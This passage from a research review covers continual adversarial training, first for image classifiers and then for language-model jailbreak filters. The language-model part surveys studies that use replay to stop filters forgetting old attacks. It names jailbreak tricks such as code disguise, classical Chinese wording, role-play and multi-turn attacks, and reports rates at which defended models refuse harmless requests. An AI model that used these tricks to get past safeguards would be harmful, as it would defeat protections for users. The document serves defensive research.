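| CIFAR-10, PGD then FGSM | +25.9 | −8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD then clean images | +26.0 | −6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM then PGD | +18.5 | +8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM then PGD | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD then FGSM | +2.5 | −3.0 |

AIR improved accuracy on both tasks in half of these sequences. Zhou and Hua describe the loss on new tasks as small and worthwhile, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for the last row, the only one where the trade-off was poor.

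The eight points lost under FGSM also overstate the harm, because the unprotected model had probably overfitted to that attack. AIR's accuracy of 52.26% is still higher than joint training's 49.81%. An attacker who can use either attack will choose the more effective one, which limits the unprotected model to at most 17.14% accuracy and AIR to at most 43.00%.

### Using two networks to protect clean accuracy

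CAD loses very little clean accuracy because it leaves the original classifier in place. Its defence model learns only from attacked images and does badly on clean ones. A small third network, the weight estimator, looks at each image and decides how much to trust each classifier:

$$z(x)=w_1\,z_{\text{original}}(x)+w_2\,z_{\text{defence}}(x)$$

Here z stands for the class scores, and the estimator supplies w₁ and w₂. Ideally, w₁ is large for clean images and w₂ is large for attacked ones.

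On CIFAR-10, CAD scored 95.8% on clean images. When Wang and colleagues removed the estimator, clean accuracy fell to 55.9%, but accuracy under attack did not change. On ImageNet-100, CAD scored 88.1% on clean images, 1.7 points below the undefended classifier and 9.3 points above the best adversarially trained model in the comparison.

These results depend on the estimator separating clean from attacked images almost perfectly. Suppose the original CIFAR-10 classifier scores 96.0%, as Bunzel reports for its architecture, and the estimator picks one classifier per image. To reach 95.8% accuracy on clean images, the estimator must send about 99.5% of them to the original classifier. If it sent only 90%, clean accuracy would be about 92%.

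The estimator was trained on images with artificial perturbations, so it might mistake a grainy night-time photograph for an attack and pass it to the weaker classifier. The main experiments don't test this or include an attacker who targets the estimator.

Combining classifiers can work under harder conditions. MixedNUTS, which also mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy in VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model. Its place on the leaderboard means that it has been tested against AutoAttack. CAD would need a similar test on the whole system before anyone could say that its robustness comes with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

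### The methods side by side

DDeR's loss of clean accuracy is harder to determine because Wang and colleagues don't report the same network's accuracy without adversarial training. DDeR's clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K ranged from 62.30% to 76.84%, depending on the attack sequence, and was 3 to 9 points higher than SSEAT's for every sequence.

The clean accuracies in the table below come from different networks, datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A fair ranking would require one network, one sequence and white-box attacks on each complete system. Rows that don't list a dataset are for CIFAR-10, and the storage column excludes the current model.

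| Method | What the defender keeps | Clean accuracy | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | Training images, newest attack's code | 90.41% | Nearly all protection against StAdv |
| ALR without replay | Training images, newest attack's code | 90.45% | More than half of the protection against StAdv |
| FT Croce with ALR | Training images, code for every attack | 87.62% | 2.8 points of clean accuracy compared with the newest attack only |
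| FT MAX | Training images, code for every attack | 83.64% | 6.8 points of clean accuracy, and longer updates |
| Worst-case training from scratch | Training images, code for every attack | 84.30% | 6.1 points of clean accuracy, and days of computing |
| SSEAT | 1,000 clean and attacked images, previous model | 81.92% | Privacy of the stored images; little or no clean accuracy compared with PGD training |
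| AIR | Previous model | 75.75% after clean images, FGSM and PGD | Up to 8 points on the newest task, and much of the protection against patches when FGSM follows |
| CAD | Original classifier, weight estimator, one average feature vector per class and attack | 95.8%; 88.1% on ImageNet-100 | 17 points of average accuracy under attack compared with its unlimited version; safety if an attacker fools the estimator |
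| DDeR | Feature mean and covariance and a router for each attack, shared experts | 62.30% to 76.84% on ImageNet-1K | Unknown amount of clean accuracy; reliability if an attacker misleads the choice of router |

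## Does the problem arise when language models are retrained against new attacks?

Language models probably do lose some robustness to earlier attacks when they are retrained against new ones, though few researchers have tested this directly. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against a changing stream of attacks, then retried attacks saved a third of the way through. These succeeded 24.5% of the time when the training had used no replay, and 7.3% when it had. Most other teams either retrain on everything at each update, which largely avoids forgetting, or don't retest the old attacks.

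### Attacks without a pixel budget

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it should refuse, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for a user. Both attacks are text, and nothing like the 8/255 limit on pixel changes applies to them. An attacker can write a prompt of any length and hide a familiar request inside a story, a code or another language.

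Adversarial training still has an inner search for the most damaging input, which *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) defines as the prompt most likely to produce the harmful answer that the attacker wants:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{x'\in S(x)}{\arg\max}\;P(y\mid x')$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is the harmful answer, and P is the probability that the model gives it. S(x) is the set of prompts that the attack can search. Searching this set is slow because a program can't change a word slightly, as PGD does with a colour value. One shortcut is to alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Researchers call this continuous adversarial training because the numbers are continuous, not because the model is updated repeatedly.

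A developer can retrain the language model itself or a separate filter, often called a guardrail, that reads each prompt and blocks harmful ones. The filter's task is close to image classification with two classes. The filter is also much smaller than the model it protects, so updating it takes less compute.

The experiments below use jailbreaks, other harmful requests, or user messages that contradict an operator's rules. They say little about instructions planted in documents.

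### Training a filter from one example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking them quickly afterwards. They gave a filter one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, then had a language model try up to 1,000 times per kind to write variants that used the same trick for other harmful requests. After training on the variants, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of modified versions by 93.6%.

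Much of the filter's protection came from the variants. When it trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the variants. But the filter learned all six kinds of attack together, so the experiment can't show whether learning a seventh would weaken its protection against the first six.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in chronological order, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The filter never changed, so the increase came from changes in the attacks rather than from forgetting.

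Retraining the filter every week prevented most of the missed jailbreaks. At a setting that blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained filter caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. After the first month, the retrained filter used its own predictions as labels, and it did as well as one retrained with human labels. Piet and colleagues tested each week's filter on the following week's prompts, which mixed old and new jailbreaks. A filter that had forgotten the popular old jailbreaks would have done badly, but the test didn't score old jailbreaks separately. It also assumed that attackers don't know about the filter.

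### Filters that learn one threat after another

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, updated one small filter on ten jailbreaks in turn. The filter detected 100% of the test prompts for every attack, and they concluded that it retained its knowledge of earlier attacks. However, they tested each attack straight after the filter had learned it, so the results can't show whether the filter later forgot that attack.

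A filter that blocks every prompt would also detect 100% of attacks, so the results on ordinary prompts matter. Yang and colleagues measured these in separate runs, resetting the filter before each attack, and reported F1 scores. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful. The test set had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, so a filter that blocked everything would score 80.3% if "unsafe" is the positive class. The version with all its parameters retrained scored 80.0% to 80.1%, so it may have been blocking almost everything. The version that trained only a small low-rank adapter scored a median of 85.2%.

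Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) did retest old threats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a filter that the security company Sangfor has run in production since spring 2026. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the company retrains the filter from its base model on all the data it has kept so far. A new version normally ships only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

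The table gives F1 scores on prompts drawn mostly from real traffic. Three of the six threats are ways to disguise harmful requests, and the other three are harmful topics that the original filter had not learned.

| Threat, in order of arrival | Original filter | After its own update | After the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese wording | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
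| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

No earlier threat ended more than 0.6 points below its first score. This is a very good result, but the method is essentially joint training on old and new data. That is practical for a company with a filter of this size, since a full update takes 16 to 24 hours. The main experiments don't include a version trained only on the newest threat, so it isn't clear how much the old data reduced forgetting.

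### Retraining the model itself

Yu and colleagues trained two language models against each other. An attacker rewrote harmful requests, and a defender learned to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. As the attacker found new strategies, the defender's training data changed. In the version with replay, about a third of the prompts in each defender update came from a pool of earlier successful attacks.

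They then took 4,000 attacks saved around each of three points in training and tried them on the final defender from the same run:

| When the attacks were saved | Success rate with replay | Success rate without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |
| Step 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Step 300 (the end) | 8.1% | 12.8% |

Without replay, older attacks worked better than recent ones, which is what forgetting would produce. With replay, their age made almost no difference.

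The size of the loss is less certain. The archive holds attacks that fooled the defender when they first appeared, so even a 24.5% success rate may be lower than the rate at that time. Measuring forgetting also requires the success rate just after the defender trained on those attacks, which Yu and colleagues don't report. They also ran each version only once, and each run produced its own attacks.

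Results for text depend on which judge is used to decide whether an answer is harmful. Yu and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, both in training and in their main tests. On one standard set of jailbreaks, the success rate against the finished defender was 6.8% according to that judge, but 25.7% according to each of two judges not used in training. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the lower figure came partly from training the defender to satisfy that judge.

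In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid forgetting by starting every update from the original model. In each of two rounds, they trained it on successful attacks paired with refusals, along with ordinary conversations. One attack, which disguises requests as computer code, succeeded against the original model 68.5% of the time but never after either update. None of the five other published attacks they retested succeeded after the second round. But they don't report how the final model did against the attacker from the first round, which would be a better test of whether its protection lasted.

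*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting in a model that learns while in use. In each scenario, an operator gives the model a set of rules, and an attacker that adapts to the model tries to talk it into breaking them. The model goes through 100 scenarios in five groups. Forgetting is again the average drop from the best score to the final score on the earlier groups.

| Method | Rules followed at the end | Forgetting (points) |
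|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | n/a |
| Past examples placed in the prompt | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The last three methods change the model's parameters and reuse stored conversations. The losses are small compared with the 24 to 43 points that image classifiers lost in single updates. However, all 100 scenarios came from one category of one benchmark, so they differ from each other much less than pixel changes differ from warping.

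### Do the remedies for images work on text?

Old jailbreaks should stay useful for replay longer than old PGD images. An image perturbation exploits the weights of one network, whereas a jailbreak often relies on a trick that works on many models. Yu and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, and its prompts succeeded 67.7% of the time on average on four models it had not trained against, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker.

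Replayed text can also go stale when it includes replies from an earlier version of the model. Fallah and colleagues store such replies along with the attacker's messages. With REINFORCE++, reusing conversations for up to 25 updates helped, but raising the limit to 50 made training unstable. Yu and colleagues avoid stale replies by storing only the prompt and having the current model answer it again.

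They also choose what to replay by how dangerous each attack still is. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated threat is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack has one success and no failures, so its estimated success rate is 67%. After two failures the estimate falls to 40%, which is below the 45% cutoff, and the program deletes the attack. (The real system also gives old results less weight.) This rule seems more sensible than SSEAT's buffer, which discards about half of each older attack's images at every stage whether or not the attack still works. But once an attack is deleted, the developer can't use it to check whether the model has become vulnerable to it again.

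AIR's altered copies are meant to preserve protection against older attacks. Peng and colleagues' variants instead keep an attack's trick and change the request, which widens protection against an attack the defender has just seen. I know of no evidence that rewording the newest jailbreak preserves protection against a different, older one. AIR's success with FGSM and PGD doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because it depends on both attacks making small changes to the same photographs.

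The distillation in Fallah and colleagues' table also serves a different purpose from AIR's. It turns written feedback into a training signal for new behaviour, while AIR uses distillation to keep the new model close to the old one.

Text does have a counterpart to feature summaries. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly searches for new jailbreak research and uses a language model to summarise each method for a knowledge base. Adding an entry doesn't overwrite any parameters, but the model may not use it. In Fallah and colleagues' test, a model with past examples in its prompt did no better than one without them.

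### Refused requests and lost usefulness

In a language model, the equivalent of lower clean accuracy is refusing harmless requests or doing ordinary tasks less well. Even small error rates matter because most prompts are harmless. If a service receives a million harmless prompts a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them rejects 1,000 a day.

Peng and colleagues set their filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data unchanged, and refusals of other harmless prompts rose only slightly. The increase would probably be somewhat larger on prompts from other sources, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of chats.

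An update can also make a filter block fewer harmless prompts. Ming and colleagues' original filter blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts because it treated the style as a threat. Training on both harmful and harmless role-play prompts cut this to 1.7%, and the filter still caught almost 98% of the harmful ones.

Replay seems to have made the defender more useful in Yu and colleagues' experiment. With replay, it complied with 94.0% of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, compared with 90.0% without. Its general answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 36.0% of the time with replay and 30.5% without. SSEAT's buffer similarly raised accuracy on clean images. Both buffers contained harmless material, since Yu and colleagues also store harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refused.

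Average scores can hide losses. Wang and colleagues' model averaged 56.2% on 11 tests before the updates and 56.3% after them, but the individual tests moved a long way:

| Test | Original model | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 68.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 60.1% | 54.1% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 57.2% | 50.6% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 28.7% | 42.7% |
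| Recognising hate speech (ToxiGen) | 41.7% | 52.6% |

The two programming tests measure similar skills, but their scores moved in opposite directions, so part of the change may come from how the model formats its answers. The decline in mathematics would still matter to people who use the model for that. Wang and colleagues also included a standard test of excessive refusals in the training data to prevent such refusals, so that test can't show whether they succeeded.

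### Whose conversations does the developer keep?

Past attacks on a language model are recorded in its users' conversations. A conversation that contains a jailbreak may also contain the user's name, a work document or a description of an illness. A filter for attacks will sometimes also flag innocent users, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a crime scene.

Some of these defences need ordinary conversations in addition to flagged ones. The weekly retraining in *JailbreaksOverTime* uses harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks, because the filter has to learn both. A company that did this with real traffic would have to keep some ordinary conversations, which its terms with customers might allow only for a limited time or not at all. Piet and colleagues would have liked to test on a provider's traffic but considered this impossible because of privacy restrictions,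 so they used jailbreaks posted online and a public collection of chats.

Sangfor's system compares live conversations with the filter's training data and sets aside the most unusual ones. Once at least 30 similar conversations have accumulated, Sangfor employees decide whether they represent a new threat. Sangfor's customers include banks, whose users might not expect a security company's staff to be able to read what they typed.

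Fallah and colleagues' system discards each conversation after a set number of updates, so it keeps conversations for a much shorter time. But the trained model can still leak their contents, and a model that produces text might repeat a memorised phrase word for word. An image classifier returns only class scores, so the reconstruction results for faces are a poor guide to this risk.

### Can synthetic attacks take their place?

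Synthetic attacks remove much of the need to keep users' conversations. Wang and colleagues started from strategies in ten published papers, and Yu and colleagues had their attacker rewrite requests from a public dataset, so neither group needed a company's user logs.

A new threat that first appears in live traffic is harder to handle this way. The language models that write Sangfor's training data need at least 30 examples to imitate, and for a new harmful topic these can be real conversations. One of these models is OpenAI's GPT-5, so customers' words may end up in a prompt to another company's model. Removing personal details first would be a sensible precaution.

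The quality of the generated attacks depends on the model that writes them. Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data because the generating models were weak in that language, and employees had to take over. Peng and colleagues found many variants that didn't faithfully reproduce the original attack. In one of their examples, a coded prompt became a vague question with no clearly harmful request. Some models also refuse to write attacks.

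Synthetic data also reflects what its designers think an attack looks like. Yu and colleagues' attacker covered all 120 combinations of 12 harmful topics and ten styles, but each attack was a single message. Another system, which spread its requests over several messages and could try ten strategies per request, succeeded on 94.9% of requests before the training and still succeeded on 79.1% afterward.

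*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences that did well on fixed sets of prompts have failed once attackers could adapt to them. The same has happened with images. To check whether a model still resists an old jailbreak, a developer should therefore let an attacker reword the jailbreak until it works or the attempts run out, rather than only replay saved copies.
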